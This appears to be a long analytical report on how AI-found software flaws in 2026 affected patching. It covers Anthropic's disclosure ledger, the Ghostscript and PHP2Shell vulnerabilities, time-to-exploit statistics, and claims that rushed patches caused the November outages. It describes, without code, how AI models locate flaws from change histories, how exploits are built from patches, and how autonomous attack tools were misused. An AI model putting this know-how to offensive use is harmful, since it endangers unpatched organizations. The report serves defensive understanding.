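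For Microsoft, though, AI seems to be the main cause of the increase. The company credits large language models for the high number of flaws found, and the monthly number was ordinary in March but rose steeply once the new models were in use. Microsoft has some reason to praise AI because it sells AI products, but Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, which make very different software, also reported sudden increases.

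The cause of the surge is harder to establish for the whole CVE catalogue. VulnCheck could trace only 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, about half a percent. Its researcher Patrick Garrity looked for Anthropic's name in CVE records, advisories, changes to Linux and Anthropic's own lists, and checked some advisories by hand. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that this method misses flaws that Microsoft or Cisco found in their own products with Anthropic's model and fixed without mentioning the model. It also leaves out everything that other companies' models found. The 442 is a minimum for one company's tools, and AI could still have caused most of the surge. An exact share is not available because a CVE entry need not state how the flaw was found.

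The catalogue also misses some repairs. Maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic has to search for those fixes itself.

### The backlog in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the open-source flaws it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details of the finding. Anyone can later use the hash to check that Anthropic has not altered those details. The project's name appears only after the period for private repair has ended.

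Garrity counted the ledger's entries by status as of 2 November 2026 and corrected an apparent error that inflated the number of reported flaws. Poireault gives the results.

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Garrity counted 202 fixes in September and only 15 more two months later, and concluded that fixes had stalled and that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick notes that the company ended its analysis with an advertisement for its products.

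The entries for reported and fixed flaws add up to 5,083, close to the 5,087 reports to maintainers on Anthropic's dashboard. But the dashboard lists 629 of these flaws as patched, almost three times Garrity's figure. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. The ledger may also be slower to show fixes, because Anthropic withholds details until the private period ends. Garrity noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, and suspected that Anthropic had not reviewed the ledger properly.

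By Anthropic's figures, maintainers fixed about 200 more flaws in the two months in which Garrity saw 15, so "stalled" is too strong. Still, the 629 flaws fixed are only about 12 percent of those reported.

Garrity also took the growing number of duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's definition doesn't support this, because a duplicate in the ledger is a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. However, Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is some evidence for his broader point.

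Anthropic found candidates faster than it reported flaws, and reported flaws faster than maintainers patched them. On 22 May, its dashboard listed 23,019 candidates, 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched, according to a copy of the text posted by Openwall (2026), a group that works on open-source security. Between then and 2 November, the totals grew by an average of about 91 candidates, 21 reports and 3 patches a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

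Maintainers will not have to patch every reported flaw, because some of the reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. In October it made this a regular service called OSS Scanner, which sends the model's findings straight to projects that ask for them. In a test of an early version, professional testers judged 85 of 97 serious findings fit to report, 11 real but duplicates and one invalid. Stenberg's results with curl were much worse. Whatever their accuracy, maintainers have to confirm the unchecked reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to those that are keeping up. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only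 as public issues, because of what its maintainers called an "avalanche".

Some of the backlog is recent. Garrity's September count had 2,096 flaws reported but not fixed, so the number more than doubled in two months. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a confirmed flaw, but unconfirmed findings have no such deadline.

Anthropic also had a backlog of findings that had not yet reached maintainers. By November, roughly 28,000 candidate flaws had neither been through an outside review nor been sent directly to a project. Outside firms had confirmed other flaws that Anthropic had not yet found time to report. Stamos had described the same situation at the AI companies in March.

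### What the backlog means for deployment

While a flaw waits in either of these queues, it has no patch, so no bank or government agency can cause an outage by installing one badly. For the open-source software in the ledger, the bottleneck in 2026 came before deployment, in checking reports and writing repairs. Large totals such as 37,966 candidates are therefore a poor guide to how many changes technicians had to install. Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of those findings. It has probably missed some that maintainers released without an advisory, but it also doesn't guarantee that many users have installed the ones it knows of.

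Commercial vendors such as Microsoft have paid staff who can confirm and repair flaws in their own code. Microsoft fixed more than 4,000 between January and mid-October, and customers then had to test and install the fixes. The claim that deployment is the bottleneck is therefore much more plausible for Windows than for a library with two volunteers. It may also hold for programs that banks and agencies write for themselves. Stanciuc reports that these organizations now run AI models over their own systems, and they can fix flaws in their own code without waiting for an outside maintainer. No public total includes those flaws.

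The open-source backlog can still strain organizations that use the software. If attackers find one of the unpatched flaws with similar tools, technicians must rely on mitigation and hardening, which can themselves cause outages. And if AI makes flaws as easy to fix as to find, maintainers could release thousands of delayed fixes within a short time. The makers of payroll programs, backup devices and scanners would then have to add each fix to their products, and the backlog would move to the organizations that install the updates.

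## The Ghostscript flaws from discovery to installed fix

Ghostscript, one of the open-source programs in Anthropic's ledger, converts PostScript and PDF documents into images, printed pages or other files. The first version appeared in 1988, and a company called Artifex now develops it. Like the imaginary library, it runs in many organizations that never chose it. Printing a file or opening one in a drawing program can start it. Kroll's *Proof of Concept Developed for Ghostscript CVE-2023-36664 Code Execution Vulnerability* (2023), about an earlier flaw, describes Ghostscript as widely used but not widely known.

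PostScript is a programming language, so opening a PostScript document means running a program that somebody else wrote. Ghostscript runs the program in a sandbox, a set of restrictions meant to stop it from running commands or reaching files on the machine. A flaw in the sandbox is most dangerous on a server that accepts documents from strangers.

Web programmers may not know that their servers run Ghostscript. A site that makes previews of uploaded pictures typically passes each file to an image library such as ImageMagick. If the library detects PostScript inside the file, it may pass the file on to Ghostscript, even if the file's name ends in .png. In *How We Hacked the Pipes* (Yibelo, 2026), the security firm pwn.ai traced 145 harmless operations in 29 image-handling interfaces to see which ones started Ghostscript. Loading or cropping a picture was enough in several common libraries,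 while others never used Ghostscript. Some programs have Ghostscript built in, so it does not appear as a separate program on the server.

Researchers reported at least three separate sets of Ghostscript flaws in 2026, which are easy to confuse.

### The flaws that Claude found

On 5 February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described a Ghostscript flaw that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Claude first tried fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random or invalid data to see whether it crashes, and then analyzed the code directly. Neither method found anything significant, so Claude turned to the project's change history, the record of every edit its programmers have made, and found an edit relevant to security. It then searched for other places where Ghostscript used the same function, found one that still had the problem, and made a file that crashed the program.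 According to The Hacker News (2026), the code lacked a bounds check, a test that data fits into the memory reserved for it.

AI found this flaw, and Artifex had fixed it before Anthropic described it. Carlini and colleagues don't say when it was reported or how old it was, though they write that some of the flaws Opus 4.6 found had gone unnoticed for decades. They demonstrated only a crash, which is less serious than letting an attacker run commands. Attackers can use the same method, since anyone can read an open-source project's history and look for places where its programmers forgot to repeat a fix.

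A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found six more flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits checked them by hand and reported them to Artifex on 5 April, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript*, an entry in the ledger. Each could make Ghostscript write data outside the memory reserved for it, and two were in code for CUPS, the usual printing system on Linux. Trail of Bits rated all six high severity and proposed a patch for each.

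Artifex acknowledged the report the same day. Anthropic dates the patch to 21 May and published the details on 17 August, but does not say how old the flaws were. The fixes probably came out in version 10.07.1, a maintenance release addressing "a number of potential security issues" and dated 19 May in the Ghostscript (2026) release notes. Artifex took about six and a half weeks to release the fixes, well within Anthropic's 90-day limit but about three times the two-week average that Anthropic reported in May for serious flaws found by Mythos. Artifex already had a proposed patch for each flaw, so it may have held the fixes for a planned release.

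### CVE-2026-125396

The third finding, CVE-2026-125396, is a use-after-free in Ghostscript's font-loading code, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. An attacker can exploit it with a malicious document to switch off the sandbox and run commands on the server. Ken Sharp, the Artifex developer who handled the fix, called the code involved "an ancient piece of code well known to be a vulnerability" and said it was hard to remove, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026).

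Nobody has published an exact age for the flaw. KBY Technologies' *Ghostscript CVE-2026-125396* says the security company VulnCheck lists every version before 10.08.0 as affected. pwn.ai got the attack to work on version 9.54.0, which dates from 2021, so the flaw is at least five years old and probably much older.

It is also unclear whether AI found the flaw. iTnews credits AI in its headline, *AI-found Ghostscript flaw turned file uploads into remote code execution*. But in *Upload2Shell* (2026), pwn.ai's own dated record, the entry for the discovery reads only "We found" and doesn't mention a tool.

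pwn.ai showed that documents could reach the flaw through about ten common applications. In one test, a print job sent without a password ran a command on a Debian 13 machine. In another, the webmail program Roundcube ran a command as soon as the recipient viewed a message, without any click on the attachment. Public forms in two add-ons for the website software WordPress also worked, in five trials out of five each. These results depended on settings, such as a form that stored uploads in the site's media library, so they don't show that every installation was open to attack. The commands also ran with the limited permissions of the account that processes files, and not with full control of the server.

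| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July | pwn.ai finds the flaw |
| By 30 July | pwn.ai shows Google that documents can reach Ghostscript in Google's own systems |
| 12 August | WordPress closes its own upload route, under a separate CVE number |
| By 2 September | pwn.ai reports the flaw to Artifex |
| 8 September | Artifex releases the fix in Ghostscript 10.08.0 |
| 12 September | Debian adds 10.08.0 to its development version |
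| 17–18 September | pwn.ai sends reports to Debian, Roundcube and other makers of affected products |
| 25 September | Debian releases a first security update for Debian 13; pwn.ai announces a zero-day without giving details |
| 10 October | Debian releases the Debian 13 version that it now lists as fixed |
| 19 October | Roundcube restricts which attachments it resizes |
| 21 October | Ubuntu announces fixed packages for seven of its releases |
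| 9 November | The flaw receives its CVE number |
| 10 November | Google fixes its own systems |
| 17 November | pwn.ai publishes its technical account |
| 23 November | Sophos reports that working attack code is public |

Artifex released the fix 43 days after the discovery, but up to 37 days passed before pwn.ai reported the flaw to it, so the repair itself may have taken less than a week. Deployment took much longer. Debian 13 users who installed the September update had another to install in October. Google, one of the companies that Rob Joyce had thought might keep up, needed more than three months after seeing pwn.ai's demonstration.

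Other Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that organizations install, were slower still. *Ghostscript sandbox escape reaches apps via file uploads* (Ferris, 2026) reports that in mid-November, about ten weeks after the release of 10.08.0, pwn.ai's survey listed Debian 12 as vulnerable and fixes for Amazon Linux as pending. SUSE was still working on fixes for several of its versions, and pwn.ai had not established whether Red Hat's current packages contained the fix. The survey covers only the state of the packages, so a listed distribution was not necessarily vulnerable to every attack pwn.ai had demonstrated.

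Version 10.08.0 also fixed other flaws. Security NEXT's *PDF処理ソフト「Ghostscript」の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) describes two that became public in October. One involves JPEG 2000 images and has a critical rating, and the other affects only Windows.

### Fixed servers that look vulnerable

The flaw received its CVE number on 9 November, two months after the fix. Many organizations use scanners that compare the software on each machine with the CVE catalogue, which had no entry for this flaw before that date.

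After that date, scanners could make the opposite mistake and report a patched server as vulnerable. Cyberdine Systems' *Ghostscript CVE-2026-125396 (Upload2Shell)* describes what a Swiss hosting company found on its own server, which ran Ghostscript 9.55.0 on Ubuntu. Ubuntu had copied the missing check into that old version, a practice called backporting, and the server had installed the update automatically on 23 October. But the server still looked years out of date and vulnerable from its version number, and Ubuntu's public list still marked the flaw as "Needs evaluation". The package's change record described the repair and noted that it had no CVE number.

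Ubuntu had not confirmed to Cyberdine that this repair was for CVE-2026-125396, but the file, the function and the missing check all matched, and pwn.ai's record independently lists Ubuntu's October update as including a fix for its finding. The server had therefore almost certainly been protected from the flaw for more than two weeks before the flaw had a CVE number. Technicians who relied on the software's version number could have spent a maintenance window replacing software that Ubuntu had already repaired.

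### Copies that a system update does not reach

Updating a server's operating system replaces the copy of Ghostscript that the operating system manages. The same server may hold other copies.

Some copies of Ghostscript are in container images, which package an application with its own versions of the software it needs. Suppose a company uses one to turn uploaded invoices into previews. Its technicians update the server, confirm that it has the new Ghostscript and close the ticket, but the invoice program still uses the old copy inside its container. Somebody has to rebuild the image with the fixed version and deploy it again. If a supplier made the image, the company has to wait for the supplier to rebuild it.

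Other copies of Ghostscript come inside commercial products. Plesk Obsidian, a control panel for web hosting, included Ghostscript 9.54.0, and pwn.ai ran a command through the copy of Roundcube supplied with Plesk. KBY Technologies reports that a restrictive security profile for the program blocked the attack when pwn.ai turned it on.

The operating system's list of installed packages leaves out all these copies. Without a software bill of materials for each product, a technician has to search inside every container image and application folder, and ask suppliers about programs that have Ghostscript built in.

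Fixing an application that uses Ghostscript doesn't fix Ghostscript itself. WordPress closed the route through its upload feature in August, four weeks before Artifex released its Ghostscript patch. A fully updated WordPress site could still have an old Ghostscript that a form add-on or the print system could reach. The Hacker News advises installing both fixes because they block the same attack chain at different points.

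### What to test before an update

Artifex often makes Ghostscript more secure by removing functions, which can break documents and programs that used them. Version 10.07.1, which probably contains the six Trail of Bits fixes, also removed a command for creating temporary files and stopped documents from using the temporary folder by default. Neither change fixed any of the six flaws, but an old accounting program that relied on the command or the folder would need to be modified.

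The Ghostscript release notes list earlier changes of the same kind. Since version 10.04.0, a document can switch to a different output device, such as another printer format, only if the person or program running Ghostscript has allowed it. Version 10.03.1 removed several non-standard commands, and the developers warned that some connected programs might stop working. In version 9.53.0, they added another part to the version number for a new policy on security fixes. This broke GSView 5, a document viewer that accepted only version numbers within a fixed range.

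A company that moves directly from Ghostscript 9.55.0 to 10.08.0 takes on all the changes made between those versions. It should test printing from the programs its staff use, including jobs that change printer settings partway through, and convert a sample of old and new documents to compare the pages with the earlier results. Technicians can check thumbnails by uploading typical files and seeing whether a preview appears. Faults caused by the upgrade are easy to miss because the website or mail system usually stays up, and the only sign may be a missing picture or a print job stuck in the queue.

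A backported fix, like Ubuntu's, carries much less of this risk because it adds one check and leaves the rest of the old version unchanged. A scanner that wrongly reports a server with the backported fix as vulnerable could lead the server's owner to do a full upgrade, which is riskier.

For organizations that can't update yet, Cyberdine suggests switching off PDF processing in ImageMagick where nobody needs previews. WordPress then shows an icon instead. pwn.ai suggests requiring a login before anyone can upload or print, but that would defeat the purpose of a public application form.

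### Ghostscript and the November outages

The commentators who blamed outages on rushed fixes generally spoke of AI-found flaws as a group. Gil (2026), in *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It’s Finding Too Many Things*, relays a congressional official's remark about "massive vulnerabilities", and the Sophos chief executive's argument in Alspach is about preparing for AI attacks in general. If any of them had Ghostscript in mind, the published evidence does not show which flaw they meant. CVE-2026-125396 was the flaw in the news that month, but its discovery is the hardest to credit to AI. The flaws that Claude certainly found had patches by February and May.

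US aviation officials lifted a national halt on departures on 14 November, three days before pwn.ai published its technical account, so the account cannot have prompted rushed patching that contributed to the halt. The September announcement or the new CVE number could have led some organizations to hurry, but no public evidence shows that either did. No one has publicly tied an outage to a Ghostscript flaw or its fix.

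The Ghostscript case is good evidence that deployment can fall far behind discovery and repair. Most flaws in the open-source ledger were still waiting for a patch, but Ghostscript already had one, and the delay came from distributions, product makers and copies that nobody had listed. The case doesn't show a rushed patch breaking a working system, which is the other half of the patch velocity argument.

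Despite the slow deployment, there were no known attacks by 22 November. On 23 November, Sophos (2026) reported that proof-of-concept attack code was available, which made waiting more dangerous for anyone who still had an old copy. Organizations whose distribution or supplier had not yet released a fix still could not patch.

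## Why organizations began to patch in a hurry in 2026

Attackers can learn where a flaw is from the patch that removes it. With an open-source program, anyone can search the change history, as Claude did with Ghostscript, and look for what was wrong with the lines the programmers changed. Vendors of commercial software usually keep their code private, but customers receive both the old and new versions, and an expert can compare them. In the imaginary library, the new check on a file's stated length strongly suggests that the old version, still running inside payroll programs and medical scanners, accepts a false length.

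This comparison used to need scarce skills. AI models now do much of it, according to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a blog post by a software developer who says he is not a security expert. He writes that when a project announces a security patch, people immediately use AI models to find the relevant change, identify the flaw and build an exploit. He thinks administrators should assume that an exploit may be in circulation as soon as a project announces a patch.

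Releasing a patch therefore starts a race in which defenders have more to do. An attacker needs one working exploit and loses little if an attempt fails. A bank has to test the patch, get approval, wait for a maintenance window and repeat the work on every affected system. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream described an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and then used it against government customers. Cohen said most companies' approval meetings would not have begun within those nine hours. Axios does not say that AI wrote the exploit.

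Meanwhile, the median time companies took to patch a critical flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to an annual report by the telecommunications company Verizon, cited by Axios.

### Where "minus seven days" comes from

After the November outages, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth warned that the mean time to exploit had fallen to "negative seven days", according to *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, estimated the same figure for 2025 in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). The mean was 63 days in 2018 and negative one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

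Mandiant counts time to exploit from the release of the patch, so an attack before the patch counts as a negative number. A few long-running secret attacks can therefore pull the mean below zero, even when attackers first use most flaws after the patch. For example, if attackers first used four flaws 2, 3, 5 and 10 days after the patch and a fifth 55 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days and the median would be three days.

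The mean time to exploit covers only flaws that somebody attacked, because the others have no such time. It doesn't measure how likely a given flaw is to be attacked.

It is also a poor argument for rushing patches, because a company that installed every patch within an hour of its release would still have been open to all the earlier attacks. Fast patching helps against the attackers who arrive later, and there are often several. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the patch came out in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards.

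Perlroth used the figure in an argument about AI in 2026, but it is for 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and the steep rise in reported flaws. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributed most successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

Later figures measure different things. Lichtenberg cites VulnCheck's median. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) cites the Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks how soon attacks follow disclosure.

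| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: mean time from patch to first attack | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck: median time from publication of the CVE to exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock: average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation | one week (2025) | one day (2026) |

An 80-day median and a one-day average cannot both describe the typical flaw. Much of the gap probably comes from which flaws each measure includes, since a list with old flaws that nobody attacked until long after publication will give a much longer time. All three measures fell, so the downward trend is fairly clear even if the typical time is not. The Zero Day Clock also forecasts an average of one minute in 2027.

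Lichtenberg's article also cites a CrowdStrike finding that is more useful to an administrator deciding how long to test a patch. When attackers used publicly available proof-of-concept code, 88 percent of the exploitation happened within 48 hours of the code's release. The release of such code is a good reason to cut a test short.

### Shorter deadlines for US agencies

The US government responded to the faster attacks on 10 June 2026, when CISA, the agency responsible for the civilian federal government's cybersecurity, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (CISA, 2026). The directive requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones.

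The shortest deadline is three days, whereas agencies previously had weeks. It applies to flaws that meet several conditions, including that attackers can exploit them automatically and that CISA lists them in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The agency must also check whether anyone has already used the flaw on its systems, because a patch does not remove an intruder.

CISA ordered agencies to hurry only some patches. At one large agency, it found that only 1 percent of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, while 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade, CyberScoop reported. An agency that follows the directive should therefore make a few changes very fast and postpone many others. It is doubtful that organizations can manage even the fast ones. In 2025, they fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 percent the year before, according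 to Verizon figures cited by CyberScoop.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told all organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates throughout their systems as AI exposed old flaws, according to The Record.

### PHP2Shell

The most alarming flaws patched in the autumn were two in PHP, a programming language that runs a large part of the web, including WordPress sites. The flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, became known together as PHP2Shell. They allow an attacker to run commands on a web server without logging in, and have a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10. Google's security company Wiz said that 70 percent of the internet was affected, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026).

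AI's role in the discovery is much better documented here than in the Ghostscript case. Silcock reports that Wiz and another security company, Calif, both found the flaws with the help of recent AI models. A human audit had already found one of them in 2024. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, did not fix it then because it had more pressing concerns, could not agree on a fix and knew of no way to turn the flaw into a working attack.

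The PHP developers planned to release the patch on 22 October 2026 and keep the details secret until then. News of the flaws leaked, so on 20 October the developers announced that they would release the patch the next day. The Foundation later blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit, and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early.

For about a day, administrators knew that their servers had a critical flaw but had no official patch to install. Silcock writes, with some exaggeration, that half the internet shut down its servers. He names Wikimedia, the art site DeviantArt, much of the UK government and Japanese banking systems among those affected. Where operators deliberately took a site offline, security pressure caused an outage before anyone had installed a patch.

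No organization could have tested the patch properly before attacks began. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patch, and reports that mass activity began soon after its release. According to Coker, Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec told a conference that the first reported attempts after the disclosure came within 19 minutes.

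*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the result as "mass patching worldwide". Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security said that large companies with strong security teams patched immediately, while small and medium-sized businesses lacked the money to do the same (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). Some organizations had to wait for suppliers. Five days after the patch, for example, Cisco had named several products that contained the flaws and was still checking others.

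The expected wave of break-ins had not come by then. A research laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, but there was no widespread successful exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Palo Alto Networks withdrew its report that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency. The best evidence of successful attacks came from a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, who recorded 35 of them on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets.

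CISA added both flaws to its catalogue on Monday, 26 October, and gave federal agencies until Thursday to fix them. This was the strictest official deadline, but it fell eight days after the patch came out, which left some time for testing.

The hurry may have been necessary even though few break-ins are known. Many of the most attractive targets had patched, so attackers could no longer use the flaws against them. Trail of Bits, the security firm from the Ghostscript case, had built an exploit that its chief executive said worked against ordinary server configurations. The firm kept it private, but an attacker might have built a similar one. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs told SC Media UK that the difference between many attempts and a working mass attack mattered for judging the threat, but that he would still tell everyone to patch.

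### Autonomous attack tools and the warnings of November and December

During the same months, criminals and state-backed hackers began using AI tools that carry out much of an attack without step-by-step human direction, though people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The best known is Artex, which its developers released as open-source software in July 2026 for organizations to test their own defenses. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) says that attackers were misusing it within weeks. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October, apparently too late to stop its spread. One count found 8,427 installations visible on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count doesn't measure the number of attackers.

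A September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that reports flaws to the owners of affected systems, showed how slowly defenders can react. Once the attackers were inside, AI agents worked independently. Faster detection would hardly have helped. Coker reports that, according to Symantec's analysis, the institute detected the attack after 19 minutes but took another 19 hours to begin responding and nine more to contain it.

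On 3 November the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of known flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

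These two statements are compatible because many of the AI-assisted attacks did not depend on newly discovered flaws. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. As examples of what attackers can now find in minutes, it gave a forgotten key and an unprotected API (a connection through which programs exchange data). Organizations deal with both by hardening their systems. The autumn attacks therefore gave organizations more reason to rush configuration changes than patches, which fits Levy's wider version of the patch velocity argument.

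The FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November and a broader warning on 5 December. In the later warning, the FBI said that attackers had used AI against organizations in several critical sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

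None of these warnings included a count showing how large the rise was, and the FBI named no victims. The NCSC also noted that the tools are "noisy", meaning easy to detect, so defenders may notice a larger share of these attacks than of the quieter ones by human intruders. Still, three agencies in two countries described the same trend within two weeks, and each sees incidents that never become public.

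### Was it right to hurry every patch?

VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of known flaws. At that rate, they would exploit about 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, and most organizations run only a small part of the affected software. An organization that rushed every patch would risk a regression 100 times to remove one or two flaws that attackers would have exploited.

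Even if attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, the number they exploit will double if the total doubles and the share holds steady. That does not seem to have happened so far. A recount of the CVE records that Lichtenberg cites found that the group of flaws needing urgent attention, because attackers were using them or seemed likely to, had hardly grown. But this group partly depends on confirmed attacks, which take time to come to light.

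The NCSC's experience is also evidence against rushing patches in general. The agency said that good ordinary practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. That practice includes installing updates promptly rather than leaving servers unpatched for months, but it doesn't require anyone to skip testing.

Defenders can reply that nobody knows in advance which flaws will belong to the 1.4 percent. For example, capable people looked at one of the two PHP2Shell flaws in 2024 and put it aside. AI makes such judgments less safe because it can turn a theoretical problem into a working attack and, as O'Brien pointed out, combine several minor flaws into a serious one. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote that the time defenders can wait for proof of an attack is shrinking for widely used products that face the internet.

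This reply is stronger when vendors bundle many fixes into one update. Suppose each of the 726 Windows flaws that Microsoft fixed in November had a 1.4 percent chance of being exploited, independently of the others. On average, attackers would exploit about ten of them, and the chance that they would exploit none is about 1 in 28,000. Even if an update fixed only 70 flaws, there would be a 63 percent chance that attackers would exploit at least one. The real odds for Windows may be quite different, and a flaw exploited somewhere in the world may not be used against a particular company. Because the fixes come in one package, the 1.4 percent figure is little help in deciding when to install a monthly Windows update. It is more useful for an organization with hundreds of separate patches for different products.

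Some patches are more urgent than others, even when administrators are uncertain about individual flaws. They usually know which servers accept connections from the internet, what data those servers hold and whether attack code is public. Under the timing model, a web server running PHP in the last week of October needed its patch at once, even at some risk of breaking the site. An accounting server with no outside connection could normally wait for a proper test. CISA's directive makes roughly this distinction, and the evidence from 2026 favors it over hurrying every patch.

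Patching faster also does not protect against flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, which is what the figure of minus seven days reflects. O'Brien concluded that organizations should measure how quickly they can mitigate an attack instead of how quickly they can patch. His company sells products for that purpose, but his point applies to the PHP servers that came under attack on 17 October, when no patch was available.

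## The argument made after the outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365 email was unreliable around the world for most of a day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures at every US airport for more than four hours, and customers of Chase and other large banks had trouble reaching their accounts. United Airlines delayed flights for about 90 minutes, Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay failed, and the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

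The organizations gave unexciting explanations, as Kuo (2026) remarked in *Patch Me If You Can*. They cited a network upgrade, a router and a software release, and none called its outage an attack. But nobody had explained why so many systems had failed within six days, and people began to look for a common cause.

Some suspected that AI had broken a system directly. The FAA had reportedly installed an AI tool for managing air traffic a few days before it halted flights. Adam Segal wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied the tool had any connection to the core radar and tracking systems. In the patch velocity argument, AI plays a less direct role: it finds flaws that people then hurry to fix.

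### Tuesday, 17 November

That Tuesday, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that AI could now identify flaws in enormous numbers of systems, which put companies and agencies under pressure to patch those flaws immediately, "often all at once". This strained "systems that weren't built to handle that pace of change", according to Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. Warner said only that this "appears to be happening".

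The word "strain" leaves the mechanism vague, since software doesn't wear out from frequent changes. Frequent patching could still overload a service if many servers restart at once and the remaining ones must carry all the traffic. Technicians might also install several changes together that work separately but not in combination. Testing each patch on its own would miss both failures, because neither is a regression in a single patch.

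Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, posted a long thread on X the same day. It drew more than a million views, according to *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026). She began cautiously, saying that she wanted "far more analysis" of why so much was breaking at once and that what she was hearing was consistent with the official message that "screwy updates" had caused most of it.

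She then described what she saw as a pattern. In the full text, which Menon reposted, she wrote that AI had tripled the number of flaws discovered and that attackers were exploiting them sooner. She said this created pressure to "compress patching windows", which made fixes more likely to break things "in unexpected, cascading ways".

In the thread, Perlroth blamed patch velocity, but also the spread of attack tools such as Artex and companies that were adding automated AI tools to fragile infrastructure. More generally, she argued that people had come to depend on software that almost nobody understands from end to end. An AI tool misbehaving on an old server would support her general warning about instability, but not the claim that hurried fixes cause outages.

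Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, said the "vulnpocalypse", a popular name for the flood of AI-found flaws, might have overshadowed the need to withstand technical problems of all sorts (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). A service that can switch to a working spare will survive a bad patch, a broken router or an attack.

### The Washington Sun's report

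That night the Washington Sun published the most specific version of the argument. It reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the outages came from rushed fixes for flaws that AI models had found. The paper's sources were three people familiar with the private talks, according to Stanciuc, whose own publication had not verified the story.

The sources said that banks and agencies were using AI models to find vulnerabilities in their own systems and hurrying to fix them, because they knew attackers had similar tools. The fixes then temporarily overwhelmed the systems. A congressional official told the paper that organizations were trying to install many patches at once.

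Perlroth dropped some of her caution after reading the report. "Sounds like this was, actually, the case," she wrote.

The report is important evidence because banks and the NSA knew what their own technicians were doing when their systems failed. They had no such knowledge of the failures at Microsoft, Apple or the FAA, so at best the report covers the banking and NSA outages.

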